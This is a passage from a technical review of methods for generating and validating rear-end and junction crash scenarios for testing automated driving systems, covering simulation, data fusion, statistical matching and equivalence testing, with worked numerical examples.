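- **Looking away.** The driver's glance away from the road delays the reaction. The lengths come from 4,604 glances in ordinary SHRP 2 driving, the longest of which lasted 6.7 seconds.
- **Following too closely.** The driver watches the road but has too little time.
- **Braking too gently.** The strongest braking comes from 45 SHRP 2 crashes.
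- **Not reacting at all.** The researchers assumed that sleepy drivers cause 10 per cent of crashes.

The model ties the first cause to how fast the lead car appears to grow in the driver's view, which depends on the TTC. A driver notices the danger when the TTC falls to about five seconds, so a glance matters only if it continues past that point. The driver starts to brake 0.5 seconds after looking back at the road.

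Suppose a car at 25 m/s approaches one travelling at a steady 15 m/s. The TTC reaches five seconds when the gap is 50 m. If the driver looks away for another four seconds, 5 m remain when braking starts. At 6 m/s²,

impact speed = √(10² − 2 × 6 × 5) = 6.3 m/s.

If the glance ends one second earlier, 15 m remain and the driver avoids the crash. But a driver who brakes at only 3 m/s² would still hit the lead car at 3.2 m/s, so a moderate glance and weak braking can together cause a crash.

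The simulations ran each original crash with 402 combinations of glance length and braking strength and produced 9,951 different crashes in total. Some originals led to many more crashes than others. Bärgman and colleagues weighted the results so that each original counted about equally, because each had happened once.

#### Comparing the simulated crashes with GIDAS

The simulated crashes had a mean Delta-v of 13.63 km/h, compared with 17.84 km/h in GIDAS. The model generates crashes of every severity, while GIDAS contains only injury crashes. Bärgman and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that a rear-end crash would enter GIDAS:

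chance of inclusion = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.15 − 0.388 × Delta-v in km/h)).

This gives a chance of about 10 per cent at a Delta-v of 5 km/h, 43 per cent at 10 km/h and 97 per cent at 20 km/h. When the researchers weighted the simulated crashes by this chance, the mean rose to 17.50 km/h, 0.34 km/h below GIDAS. The estimated share of people with serious injuries was 6 per cent higher than the GIDAS figure.

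A simpler model, in which the driver reacts to the lead car's brake lights after a random delay, produced a mean Delta-v of 22.55 km/h and more than doubled the estimated share of serious injuries. It could not be used for 35 of the 103 crashes, because in those the lead car was standing still or did not brake.

The close match for the crash-causation model depends partly on the correction, which relies on an estimate of the chance of inclusion. The researchers based this estimate on Swedish insurance data and an assumption that 70 per cent of rear-end crashes cause damage but no injuries. Varying the assumed share from 55 to 85 per cent moved the mean by about 2.6 km/h, more than seven times the remaining gap.

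The choice of glance data also affected the results. The researchers first used glances from 20 Volvo employees on a Swedish motorway, none longer than 2.6 seconds, which gave a mean 1.4 km/h lower. They switched to SHRP 2 after realising how much rare long glances matter, and the match with GIDAS improved. The switch was reasonable because the employees knew they were in an experiment, but it means the comparison is no longer a fully independent test.

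A second check was less favourable. The researchers ranked each original crash by Delta-v among the crashes simulated from it. With a perfect model, the ranks would be spread evenly from mildest to most severe, but too many were near the severe end. This bias had not shown up in the means, which matched closely.

When Bärgman and colleagues made every driver fail to react, the mean Delta-v was 27.00 km/h, about twice the full model's mean before correction. So if Olleja and colleagues had given the highD and SHRP 2 drivers in their 2022 comparison realistic glances and braking, the artificial crashes would have been even milder. They also noted that nobody had systematically tested the effect of adding glances to events that did not end in a crash.

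The main advantage of modelling the cause is that analysts can change it. Bärgman and colleagues simulated an ideal driver monitoring system that prevents every glance longer than three seconds. The system avoided 37 per cent of the crashes, and one with a two-second limit avoided 51 per cent. No real system would work so well, but a model in which every driver is asleep could not produce such an estimate.

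### Later work from the same group

In later work, the Gothenburg researchers mostly combined data sources. Wu and colleagues built a set of synthetic rear-end crashes covering the full range of severity and propose it as a benchmark for crashes generated by other methods. Olleja's thesis uses 174 of these crashes to study whether drivers look away less when they follow closely. Olleja removed the original evasive action and added glances from more than 6,000 hours of driving. At a time gap of 0.7 seconds, drivers' shorter glances reduced the estimated crash risk by about 25 per cent, but the risk remained much higher than at longer gaps.

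The thesis also applies the method to cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues took 38 SHRP 2 near-crashes in which another car cut in, and replaced the real driver's braking with that of the two driver models UN Regulation No. 157 uses to represent a competent and careful driver. One model braked 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three of the events. The other braked 0.7 seconds earlier on average, sometimes before the other car had moved far sideways. Near-crashes suit this test because the real driver avoided a crash in every one, which gives a clear standard for the model. The 38 events do not need to represent cut-ins in general for this test.

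### Simulating traffic until something goes wrong

Altering a recording produces only crashes that start from a recorded situation. In a *traffic simulation*, all the cars follow models of how people keep their distance, change lanes and brake. Engineers usually fit these models to naturalistic data. New situations arise as the cars interact, and a crash happens when several unfavourable choices coincide. The simulation can run for any length of time and includes the surrounding traffic, which a reconstruction often lacks. It also includes the uneventful driving between crashes, which provides the exposure needed to calculate a crash rate.

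Most of the computing time goes on that uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* reduces it by making dangerous choices more frequent than they are in real traffic and then correcting the result. The estimate from n simulated runs is

crash probability = (1 ÷ n) × sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash

weight of a run = p ÷ q.

Here p is the probability of the run's choices in real traffic, according to the fitted models, and q is the probability with which the simulation drew them. A situation that the simulation draws more often than the models predict therefore counts for less. On average, the estimate equals the one from an unaltered simulation.

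Suppose a lead car brakes hard in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, 1 in 50 of these hard-braking encounters ends in a crash, and ordinary braking never does. An engineer simulates 10,000 encounters and makes the lead car brake hard in half of them.

| | Hard braking | Ordinary braking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in real traffic (p) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the simulation (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
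| Weight | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000002, or two crashes per million encounters, which matches the true rate of 0.0001 × 1/50. An unaltered simulation would need 50 million encounters to produce 100 crashes.

The weights can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose one of the ordinary encounters ends in a crash, perhaps because the driver behind was asleep. That run has a weight of 2.0, so the crash adds 200 crashes per million encounters to the estimate, a hundred times what all the other crashes add together. Most sets of 10,000 runs would contain no such crash and give estimates that are slightly too low, while a few would contain one and give estimates that are far too high. Importance sampling saves time only if the engineer knows in advance which choices lead to crashes and makes those more frequent.

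When a run contains several altered choices, their weights multiply. If a cut-in with a weight of 0.01 precedes the hard braking, the run has a weight of 0.000002. In a long simulation with many altered choices, a few runs can have nearly all the weight. In their 2023 study of lead cars, Wu and colleagues describe the *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, an approach that alters the other vehicles' behaviour only sparsely. It needs fewer simulated miles, and the estimate remains unbiased.

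#### The limits of the behaviour models

"Unbiased" here means only that the estimate agrees with the fitted models. If the recordings contain four hard brakings in 40,000 encounters, the true rate could plausibly be between about a quarter and two and a half times the recorded rate. The estimated crash rate would be wrong by the same factor, and extra runs would not correct it.

Severity is even harder to get right. Olleja doubts that models based on braking like that in highD could produce realistic crashes, since very few of the dataset's 110,000 vehicles braked hard. Such models might also fail to produce the catch-up crashes missing from the 2022 study, unless they include drivers who fail to notice a slow or stationary car for several seconds. Extreme value methods may help to find critical events in ordinary driving, but Olleja notes that nobody has yet explored whether these methods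 yield realistic crash motion.

Olleja found no traffic simulation study that had validated its crashes against the severity of real ones, using measures such as Delta-v or injury risk. Until studies do this, engineers have better grounds for using these simulations to find a vehicle's weaknesses than to estimate the injuries it would prevent.

Engineers looking for weaknesses can leave out the weights. Peng and colleagues built the *nuCrash* dataset with CrashSim, their generator guided by real crashes. The dataset contains many more crashes and near-crashes than nuScenes, a collection of ordinary recordings. They ran five automated driving planners on both datasets and found much clearer differences between the planners' performance on nuCrash.

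## Combining crash data and naturalistic data in one scenario set

Crashes generated from naturalistic driving data tend to be too mild, while crash databases leave out most of the mild ones. An analyst who needs the full range of severity in the right proportions has to use both, but can't simply pool them, because each dataset has different gaps and the same crash almost never appears in two of them. For this reason, *Categorizing Data-Driven Methods for Test Scenario Generation to Assess Automated Driving Systems*, a survey from Dresden, adds a "scenario fusion" step between the usual steps of finding scenarios in the data and generating new ones.

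Researchers in Gothenburg combined crash records with naturalistic driving data from SHRP 2 to generate rear-end crashes. A group in Dresden added motion data from drone recordings to police reports.

### A rear-end set from three databases

The set that Wu and colleagues published in 2025 contains 5,000 simulated rear-end crashes. It is meant to represent those in the US, from light contact to severe impact. Twelve numbers describe each crash:

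| Concerns | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Both cars | Gap five seconds before impact |
| Lead car | Starting speed, two accelerations, three durations |
| Following car | Starting speed, strongest braking |
| Following driver | Preferred time gap; how long the driver keeps looking away after the TTC falls to five seconds; when the driver sets off regardless of the car ahead |

The numbers describing the lead car come from the group's earlier model, which represents speed as up to three straight lines. The last number is for an odd pattern in the Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM), in which both cars are standing still until the rear car sets off and hits the one in front. Wu and colleagues suspect that distraction causes these crashes, which make up 9.2 per cent of their weighted total.

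No database contains all twelve numbers, so the researchers took what they could from each:

| Source | Crashes | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| CISS, general files | 748 | Mass of both cars |
| CISS, EDR files of striking cars | 408 | Following car's speed, lead car's Delta-v |
| SHRP 2, recordings from striking cars | 116 | Following car's speed and Delta-v |
| SHRP 2, with the gap estimated from video | 37 | Both speeds, the gap, following car's Delta-v |
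| PCM | 861 | Both speeds, the gap, lead car's Delta-v |
| Earlier study of lead cars (CISS and SHRP 2) | 132 | Lead car's speed profile and Delta-v |

Only the PCM and 37 SHRP 2 crashes cover the motion of both cars. The PCM contains injury crashes with reconstructed speeds, and 37 crashes are too few to show how speeds, gaps and braking go together. Wu and colleagues therefore worked in four steps:

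1. Weight the following-car records from CISS and SHRP 2 so that their severity matches a reference distribution.
2. Weight the two-car crashes to match those records, and measure how the two cars' motion is related.
3. Pair following-car records with lead-car records so that this relation holds.
4. Weight the two-car crashes again, this time to match the pairs.

The lead car's Delta-v is the common measure of severity. A SHRP 2 recording from the striking car gives only that car's Delta-v, which the researchers converted to the lead car's using the ratio of the two cars' masses. SHRP 2 does not give the lead car's mass, so they drew the ratio from a distribution fitted to the 748 CISS crashes.

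#### Weighting by nearest neighbours

The reference distribution of severity comes from the 132 lead-car crashes, in which minor crashes have most of the weight. The 524 following-car records contain far too many severe crashes. The usual correction sorts crashes into severity bands and gives each band its true share. But if a band has no crashes, the calculation divides by zero, and Wu found such bands in the combined data.

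Wu and colleagues instead draw severities from the reference distribution one at a time. For each draw, they divide a weight of one among the most similar crashes in the file, giving more to the nearer ones. They choose the number of neighbours that gives the best overall match. In the invented example below, the draws are 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20 km/h, and the two nearest crashes share each weight.

| Crash in the file | Delta-v (km/h) | Total weight |
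|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.83 |
| B | 10 | 1.17 |
| C | 18 | 0.71 |
| D | 25 | 0.29 |
| E | 40 | 0 |

The draw of 8 km/h is 2 km/h away from B and 3 km/h away from A, so B receives a weight of 0.6 and A receives 0.4. Crash E is never one of the two nearest crashes, so it receives no weight. The mean Delta-v falls from 19.6 to 9.2 km/h, compared with 8.2 km/h in the draws. The remaining difference arises because the file has no crash milder than 5 km/h, so crash A represents crashes at 3 and 4 km/h. The method runs even when a band is empty, but the result does not show that the band was empty.

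In the real data, 324 of the 524 records kept a weight above zero. Weighting shifted the distribution of starting speeds lower, as expected when mild crashes count for more.

#### What weighting did to the correlations

Wu and colleagues then weighted the roughly 900 two-car crashes to match these records in severity and in the following car's speed. This changed how the two cars' motion was related:

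| Correlation of the following car's starting speed with | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's starting speed | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Lead car's strongest deceleration (a negative acceleration) | −0.20 | −0.54 |

At a correlation of 0.53, the lead car's speed accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in the follower's speed, and at 0.78 it accounts for 61 per cent. One likely reason for the change is that severe crashes often involve a fast car and a slow or stationary one, while in mild crashes both cars tend to travel at similar speeds. Another is the group of followers at exactly 50 km/h, probably because experts assumed that speed. Weighting reduced the influence of both.

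A model fitted to the raw files would give the wrong mix of severities and the wrong combinations of speeds. The simulated set would contain too many cars running into much slower ones.

#### Pairing cars from different crashes

The following-car and lead-car records come mostly from different crashes. Pairing them at random would remove any link between the two cars' speeds and produce many pairs in which the lead car is much faster and drives away.

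The lead car is rarely the faster one at the start, so the rule pairs each following car with a random unused lead car that is at most 1.31 m/s faster, starting with the slowest follower. Suppose the followers travel at 5, 12 and 20 m/s, and the lead cars at 3, 10 and 18 m/s. The follower at 5 m/s can only be paired with the lead car at 3 m/s. The follower at 12 m/s must then be paired with the lead car at 10 m/s, which leaves the one at 18 m/s for the fastest follower.

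Strict order makes the link between the speeds too strong, so some followers choose before the others, in random order. Wu and colleagues tried different shares of these early choosers and found that 16 per cent reproduced both target correlations, 0.78 and −0.54.

These artificial pairs serve as a target, not as scenarios, for weighting the two-car crashes a second time on both starting speeds, the lead car's braking and its Delta-v. After this step, 852 crashes had nonzero weight. A strength of the method is that the gap between the cars still comes from real crashes, though nearly all of those gaps are reconstructed.

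### From weighted crashes to simulated ones

Wu and colleagues sorted the weighted crashes into six groups and fitted a separate distribution to each, because no simple curve could describe them all.

| Five seconds before impact | Does the following driver brake? | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Follower is closing in on a moving car | Yes | 30.9% |
| Follower is closing in on a moving car | No | 9.6% |
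| Follower is closing in on a stationary car | Either | 13.1% |
| Both cars are stationary | Either | 16.3% |
| Lead car is at least as fast as the follower | Yes | 17.5% |
| Lead car is at least as fast as the follower | No | 12.6% |

In 46 per cent of the crashes, the gap was not yet shrinking five seconds before impact, so the conflict develops entirely within the simulated period.

The researchers drew 10,000 artificial two-car records from the six distributions and 10,000 lead-car speed profiles from their earlier model. They matched records to profiles by the lead car's starting speed and strongest deceleration, which both contain. A record in which the lead car starts at 12 m/s and later brakes at 5 m/s² would therefore get a speed profile with nearly the same values.

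A driver model then moves the following car. One part, borrowed from traffic-flow research, governs acceleration, and the other governs braking. The braking part adds up evidence of danger from how fast the lead car grows in the driver's view, counts only part of that evidence while the driver looks away, and starts braking when the total is large enough. Its settings come from 13 SHRP 2 crashes and near-crashes.

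For each record, the simulation varies the time gaps, glances and speed profiles until the cars collide. A run counts only if the cars collide 4.8 to 5.2 seconds after the start, because the source data cover five seconds. This gave 5,000 usable crashes. Some combinations of values produce a collision in that window more often than others, which distorts the sample. Wu and colleagues corrected for this with *iterative proportional fitting*, which adjusts the weights to match the reference distribution of one variable, then the next, and repeats until all fit as well as possible.

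This last step probably makes the simulated drivers too attentive. It forces the crashes to match glances from normal driving in SHRP 2, but drivers who crash have looked away at the wrong moment more often than drivers in general. This matters little for a test of emergency braking, which responds to the car ahead, but it would matter a great deal for a system that monitors the driver's eyes.

#### The checks and their limits

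The researchers ran 61 statistical tests to compare the simulated crashes with the reference distributions. Two showed a significant difference. The researchers note that about three would do so by chance at the 5 per cent level even if the distributions matched.

But both differences look systematic. Among crashes that begin with both cars stationary, the simulated and reference distributions of the gap differ by up to 50 percentage points, because too few simulated crashes have a small gap. Wu and colleagues trace this to the driver model, in which a stationary car sets off only when there is enough room ahead. The other difference is that too few simulated crashes have a lead car that pulls ahead and never brakes, which also comes from the model's cautious acceleration. Using the set to test braking systems in queues would give the systems more room than real drivers leave.

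Most of the 61 tests also compare the simulated crashes with distributions they were weighted to match. The Delta-v comparison is more informative because the final weighting did not use Delta-v. It showed no significant difference, although the two curves were up to 12 percentage points apart. With only 130 reference crashes, the test could miss differences of that size. Part of the gap may come from the reference data, because recording speed ten times a second can miss the lead car's peak speed after impact.

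The combined set covers crashes with a Delta-v of up to 13.8 m/s (50 km/h), compared with 7.4 m/s (27 km/h) for SHRP 2 alone, and still includes the mild crashes.

#### Why the method stops at rear-end crashes

Both the lack of reliable data on sideways motion and the procedure itself limit the method to rear-end crashes. The method can pair a recording of a lead car from one crash with a recording of a follower from another because the driver in front mostly doesn't respond to the car behind. It also relies on all the motion running along one line and on a single Delta-v to place every crash on the same scale.

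This method does not work for a left turn across oncoming traffic. The turning driver judges the oncoming car, and the oncoming driver may brake when the turn begins. If an engineer paired a turning car from one crash with an oncoming car from another, each would be responding to a vehicle that is not in the scenario. To extend the method to these turns, researchers would need many recordings that include both cars.

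### Joining police records to drone recordings

The Dresden researchers use *statistical matching* to add the motion data that German police records lack. The method fills in values missing from one file by copying them from the most similar records in another. Statisticians use it to combine surveys of different people. For example, *Data Fusion for Joining Income and Consumption Information* (2020) combines a survey of household incomes with one of household spending.

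The invented records below show how it works. P marks a police record and D a drone record.

| Record | Conflict type | Time of day | Injury | Speed of oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Rush hour | Serious | ? |
| P2 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Rush hour | Slight | ? |
| P3 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Midday | Slight | ? |
| D1 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Rush hour | – | 34 km/h |
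| D2 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Rush hour | – | 46 km/h |
| D3 | Left turn across oncoming traffic | Midday | – | 49 km/h |
| D4 | Following in one lane | Midday | – | – |

Both files contain the conflict type and the time of day, so the software matches records on these two variables. Only D3 matches P3, so the software gives P3 the speed from D3. D1 and D2 both match P1 and P2, so the software chooses between them at random. If it matches D1 to P1, the finished file contains a crash with serious injuries at 34 km/h and one with slight injuries at 46 km/h. Matching adds variables to the three crashes in the police file but does not add any crashes.

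*Validating automated driving systems by using scenario-based testing* (2022), which sets out the Dresden procedure, proposes three matching variables: the three-digit crash type that German police assign, the type of collision and the road users' errors.

#### A test with known answers

An earlier paper by the group, *Use Information You Have Never Observed Together* (2020), tested matching by joining two samples of crash data and comparing the filled-in values with the real ones. A random forest, a machine learning method, predicted 78.7 per cent of the values correctly. Copying values from the most similar record got only 67 per cent right, but it better preserved how often each value occurred.

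Suppose 80 per cent of cars go straight on and 20 per cent turn. A method that always predicts "straight on" is right 80 per cent of the time, but the finished file contains no turns. Copying keeps the turns but assigns some of them to the wrong crashes. Copying may therefore be better for estimating safety impact, which depends on proportions, despite its lower accuracy.

The researchers also combined crash data with more than 23,000 car paths from one German junction. They did not know the true values in this case, so they could show only that the procedure ran.

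### The Dresden observation study

Few drone datasets include the variables that police use, so Bäumler and colleagues planned their own recordings so that they could be matched with police data. They listed 122 variables and filmed two junctions where police had recorded five relevant crashes between 2005 and 2021. They filmed for more than 27 hours from June to August 2022, in four 90-minute daytime slots spread evenly over the weekdays.

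Software found 185 conflicts at the three-way junction and 448 at the four-way junction, and sorted them by the police's crash types. The pilots' notes on driver errors were meant to supply another matching variable but were hard to use. One pilot noted 241 errors and the other 11. Each filmed only one junction, so the difference could come from the traffic or from the pilots. The team could link an error to only 7 of the 633 conflicts, partly because a note made a second or two late can be matched to the wrong car.

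To check whether the conflicts were relevant to crashes, the researchers used extreme value theory to predict how many crashes a year each type would cause:

| Junction and conflict type | Conflicts used | Predicted crashes a year | Police-recorded crashes, 2005–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way, following in one lane | 185 | 15.7 | 1 |
| Three-way, two other types | None filmed | – | 3 |
| Four-way, following in one lane | 263 | 0.012 | 0 |
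| Four-way, left turn across oncoming traffic | 13 | 1.3 | 1 |

At the predicted rate of 1.3 a year, the four-way junction would have had about 22 left-turn crashes in 17 years, but police recorded one. The prediction for the three-way junction was nearly 270 crashes, and police again recorded one. Unreported crashes cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Bäumler and colleagues found that the software sometimes drew the box around a car inaccurately, so that a car passing to one side of another seemed about to hit it.

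The published formula also appears to leave out the number of conflicts in each observation period. It multiplies the chance that one conflict becomes a crash only by the number of periods in a year. Including the 13 left-turn conflicts raises the prediction from 1.3 to about 16 crashes a year. The car-following prediction for the four-way junction rises from 0.012 to about 3 crashes a year, so the only prediction that seemed to agree with the police records no longer does.

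Bäumler and colleagues treated a conflict type as suitable for matching if its estimated crash risk was clearly above zero. A large overestimate of the risk would easily meet this criterion, so meeting it provides little evidence that the filmed conflicts resemble the crashes.

### From 74 crashes to a braking test

*Test Scenario Fusion* (Bäumler and Prokop, 2024), a later study, gives the full procedure. It matched 74 crashes from police records with 1,648 scenarios from traffic observation. The police file had 269 variables, the observation file had 122, and the combined file has more than 350. If no variables were lost, the two original files shared at most about 40.

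Bäumler and Prokop derived three logical scenarios from the 74 extended crashes and used them to test an automatic emergency braking system in a traffic simulation with models of driver behaviour. This is a sensible use of the data because the simulation varies the starting values and the driver models supply the reactions, so the matched motion has to provide little more than realistic starting conditions.

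*Test Scenario Fusion* calls the match satisfactory and recommends longer observation and better data collection. There were about 22 observed scenarios for each crash, but rare types may have far fewer good candidates. At the four-way junction in the earlier study, the drone filmed 269 car-following conflicts but only 13 left turns across oncoming traffic, the type that had led to a crash.

### When linked records do not belong together

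*Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) states two conditions for matching. Both files must be samples from the same population, and among records with the same values for the shared variables, the values found in only one file must be independent of those found only in the other. *Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* (2015) calls this independence "unverifiable", since no record contains both kinds of value.

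In the example with P1 and P2, independence means that injury is unrelated to speed among left-turn crashes in the rush hour, which is clearly false. A larger invented sample of 200 such crashes illustrates the consequences. Half of the crashes happen at 40 km/h and half at 70 km/h, and the drone data contain the correct mix of speeds.

| | Real crashes | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries in 100 crashes at 40 km/h | 10 | 30 |
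| Serious injuries in 100 crashes at 70 km/h | 50 | 30 |
| Serious injuries if a system slows every car to 40 km/h | 20 | 60 |

In reality the system would reduce serious injuries from 60 to 20, but in the matched file the risk is the same at both speeds, so the system seems to prevent none. The totals for injury and speed are correct, and an engineer who inspected the scenarios one by one would find no fault, since people do sometimes suffer serious injuries at 40 km/h. The analyst can avoid this error by calculating injuries from the simulated impact speeds and ignoring the police code, but the result then depends on the speeds being right.

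Speeds taken from naturalistic data and assigned to crash records are wrong if the two datasets describe different populations. The Dresden drones filmed each junction for about 14 hours, in good weather, and recorded no crashes. Drivers travelling at 70 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit are rare in ordinary traffic but much more common in severe crashes. If the drones filmed no such drivers, all 200 crashes would get a speed of 40 km/h, and a braking system that copes only with that speed would seem to prevent every one. The filmed conflicts also ended safely, often because someone reacted in time. An engineer who copies the whole movement into a crash scenario, rather than only its start, also copies any reaction that prevented a crash.

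The Gothenburg method can produce the same errors. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is following one at 28 m/s in one real crash, and a car at 10 m/s is following one at 8 m/s in another. The speed difference is 2 m/s in both. Swapping the lead cars puts the car at 30 m/s behind the one at 8 m/s, a difference of 22 m/s. This pair looks realistic because such crashes do happen, but neither real crash had such a large speed difference.

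Wu and colleagues use two-car crashes that show how the speeds are related, a safeguard the Dresden match lacks. The safeguard depends on the quality of the crash data, which come almost entirely from German reconstructions. Wu and colleagues assume that rear-end crashes happen in similar ways in Germany and the US, even if some kinds are more frequent in one country. Weighting can correct for differences in frequency, but not for errors in speeds that an expert guessed. The 113 CISS crashes with recorder files for both cars could be used to check the 0.78 correlation against measured American speeds.

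The procedure also does not link glances to following distance, except by requiring that a crash results. Olleja's later work shows that drivers look away more briefly when they follow closely, so some simulated drivers probably combine a short gap with a long glance that few real drivers would risk.

*Categorical Data Fusion Using Auxiliary Information* explains that outside information can replace the independence assumption. GIDAS could supply this information for the Dresden match because it contains both police crash types and reconstructed speeds. Even a small sample would show whether severe left-turn crashes involve faster oncoming cars than the matched file suggests.

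Without such a sample, an analyst can still measure how much the missing link between speed and injury matters by matching the records in two extreme ways. In the invented sample, matching the fastest cars with the serious-injury crashes puts all 60 of those crashes at 70 km/h, and the system then seems to prevent all 60 injuries. If the records are matched as though speed and injury were unrelated, the system seems to prevent none. The true figure is 40, but the matched data are equally consistent with any figure from 0 to 60.

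## Testing whether a scenario set represents real crashes

Errors like those in the matched left-turn file are in the proportions and combinations across a set, so analysts need ways to test the whole set.

### Plausible scenarios and representative sets

A scenario is *plausible* if the cars move within physical limits and the drivers behave as people sometimes do. Representativeness is a property of the whole set, and depends on how closely the mix of scenarios matches the mix of real crashes. A thousand accurate reconstructions of fatal crashes are all plausible, but the set represents rear-end crashes in general very poorly because most of those are not fatal. Wu observes in a doctoral thesis that most studies check plausibility and leave representativeness implicit.

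In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two assessors rated how well simulated crashes matched the reports they were based on. For crashes at T-junctions, nearly 90 per cent of the ratings fell in the top two of four grades. But the pipeline generated 2,000 random variations of each crash regardless of how common it was, so the ratings don't measure whether the set contains crashes in realistic proportions. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) raise a similar doubt about generated critical scenarios, since it is unclear how these relate to the crashes and near-crashes that automated vehicles have actually had.

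Peng and colleagues sorted real crashes and those from their generator, CrashSim, into five broad categories and compared the proportions. They measured the mismatch by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. If real crashes split 50, 30 and 20 per cent across three categories and generated ones 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the distance is (10 + 5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points. CrashSim came closest to the real crashes among the methods they compared. The distance ranks the generators, but an analyst also needs a limit on the acceptable mismatch to decide whether the best one is good enough.

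### Significance tests and equivalence tests

Researchers often compare a generated set with real crashes by means of a significance test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, looks at the share of crashes below each value of, say, Delta-v and finds the largest gap between the two sets. The difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two samples from the same population. For two sets of n crashes each, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n) at the usual 5 per cent level:

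| Crashes in each set | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| 50 | 27 percentage points |
| 500 | 8.6 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 2.7 percentage points |

With 50 crashes in each set, the share of severe crashes could differ by 25 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant. With 5,000, a three-point difference is significant, although it may hardly affect the estimate of a system's benefit. Having less data therefore makes it easier to get a non-significant result, which looks like evidence that the scenario set represents real crashes.

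In *equivalence testing*, long established in medicine and psychology, the analyst presumes that two sets of data differ until there is evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The analyst first chooses the range of differences to tolerate. Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025) use a Bayesian form of the method in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*. They fit a statistical distribution to each scenario set and calculate a 95 per cent interval containing the most probable values of the difference. They count the two sets as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the tolerated range.

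Suppose an analyst tolerates a difference of five percentage points in the share of severe crashes.

- An interval from 1 to 4 points shows that the sets are equivalent.
- An interval from 8 to 14 points shows that they differ too much.
- An interval from −4 to 12 points leaves the question open, so the analyst cannot accept the set.

Small samples give wide intervals, so a lack of data now counts against the set.

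### Reconstructed German crashes against a reference set

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 866 reconstructed rear-end crashes from the Pre-Crash Matrix (PCM). As a reference, they used their combined set of 5,000 simulated crashes, reweighted to imitate GIDAS, which includes only crashes with injuries.

They compared the lead car's Delta-v, the strongest deceleration of each car, and the *no-return time*, which is how long before the impact the crash becomes unavoidable even if the following car brakes at 9 m/s². For example, a car approaching a stationary car at a steady 18 m/s (65 km/h) needs 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18 m to stop. It covers that distance in one second, so the no-return time is one second, and an emergency braking system has to act earlier than that to prevent the crash.

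In the table, each ratio is the share in the PCM divided by the share in the reference.

| Measure | Statistic | 95% interval | Tolerated range | Within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's Delta-v | Difference in means (m/s) | −0.11 to 0.27 | −1 to 1 | Yes |
| | Largest gap between distributions | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.05 | No |
| | Ratio of shares at 15 km/h or more | 0.91 to 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.05 | No |
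| No-return time | Largest gap, from one second upwards | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.10 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares at one second or more | 0.68 to 0.95 | 0.90 to 1.10 | No |
| Lead car's strongest deceleration | Largest gap, cars that braked | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.15 | Yes |
| | Ratio of shares that did not brake | 0.81 to 1.02 | 0.80 to 1.20 | Yes |
| Following car's strongest deceleration | Largest gap, cars that braked | 0.13 to 0.22 | 0 to 0.15 | No |
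| | Ratio of shares that did not brake | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 1.20 | No |

A measure passed the equivalence test only if all its statistics met the criteria, and only the lead car's strongest deceleration passed. By contrast, significance tests found no significant difference in Delta-v (p = 0.17), which had failed the equivalence test, but found one in the lead car's deceleration, which had passed.

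These verdicts depend largely on the tolerated ranges, which Wu and colleagues describe as purely illustrative. They made the ranges for Delta-v strict to bring out the contrast with significance testing. Delta-v would have passed under the looser ranges they used for the no-return time. The failure on the following car's braking depends less on the choice of range. Their overall rule allowed one of the two deceleration measures to miss its range by a quarter. That would raise the limit on the gap from 0.15 to about 0.19, but the interval extends to 0.22.

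This result doesn't show that expert reconstructions are inaccurate, because the reference is itself the output of a model and represents American crashes, while the PCM represents German ones. The mismatch in the following car's braking could come from the reconstructions, the driver model or a real difference between the countries.

Agreement between the sets is not independent evidence either, since nearly all the two-car crashes behind the reference came from the PCM. The lead-car result is the most informative, because the speed profiles of the reference's lead cars derive from measured American data. It modestly supports the peak decelerations that German experts reconstruct, but not their timing of the braking, which the measure leaves out.

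### Weighting the deviations by remaining injuries

The size of the largest gap between two distributions also doesn't show where they differ. Wu illustrates this with the TTC at the moment drivers start to brake. Two generated sets can both have a largest gap of 0.1 from the reference, one in urgent situations and the other in relaxed ones. The gap in urgent situations could badly distort an estimate for emergency braking, while the other would hardly affect it.

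In 2026 Wu, Sander and colleagues, in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios*, therefore added weights for different parts of the distribution:

1. Sort the reference crashes by the measure, divide them into bins of equal size, and apply the same boundaries to the set under test.
2. Simulate the reference crashes with the safety system, and calculate the average risk of at least a moderate injury that remains in each bin.
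3. Divide this risk by a baseline of 2 per cent to get the bin's weight. A tiny constant keeps the weight above zero.

A bin in which the system leaves an average injury risk of 4 per cent has a weight of about 2. If the system prevents every injury in a bin, errors there count for almost nothing. Two statistics then summarise the mismatch:

worst-bin statistic = largest value of (difference in share ÷ reference share × weight)

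total statistic = sum over all bins of (difference in share × weight).

Both ignore the sign of the difference. The limits are 0.10 and 0.05, so a bin with a weight of 1 may be off by at most a tenth of its share and at most five percentage points. The invented set below has too many mild crashes and too few severe ones.

| Bin | Reference share | Share in the tested set | Weight | Relative difference × weight | Difference × weight |
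|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 20% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 20% | 22% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
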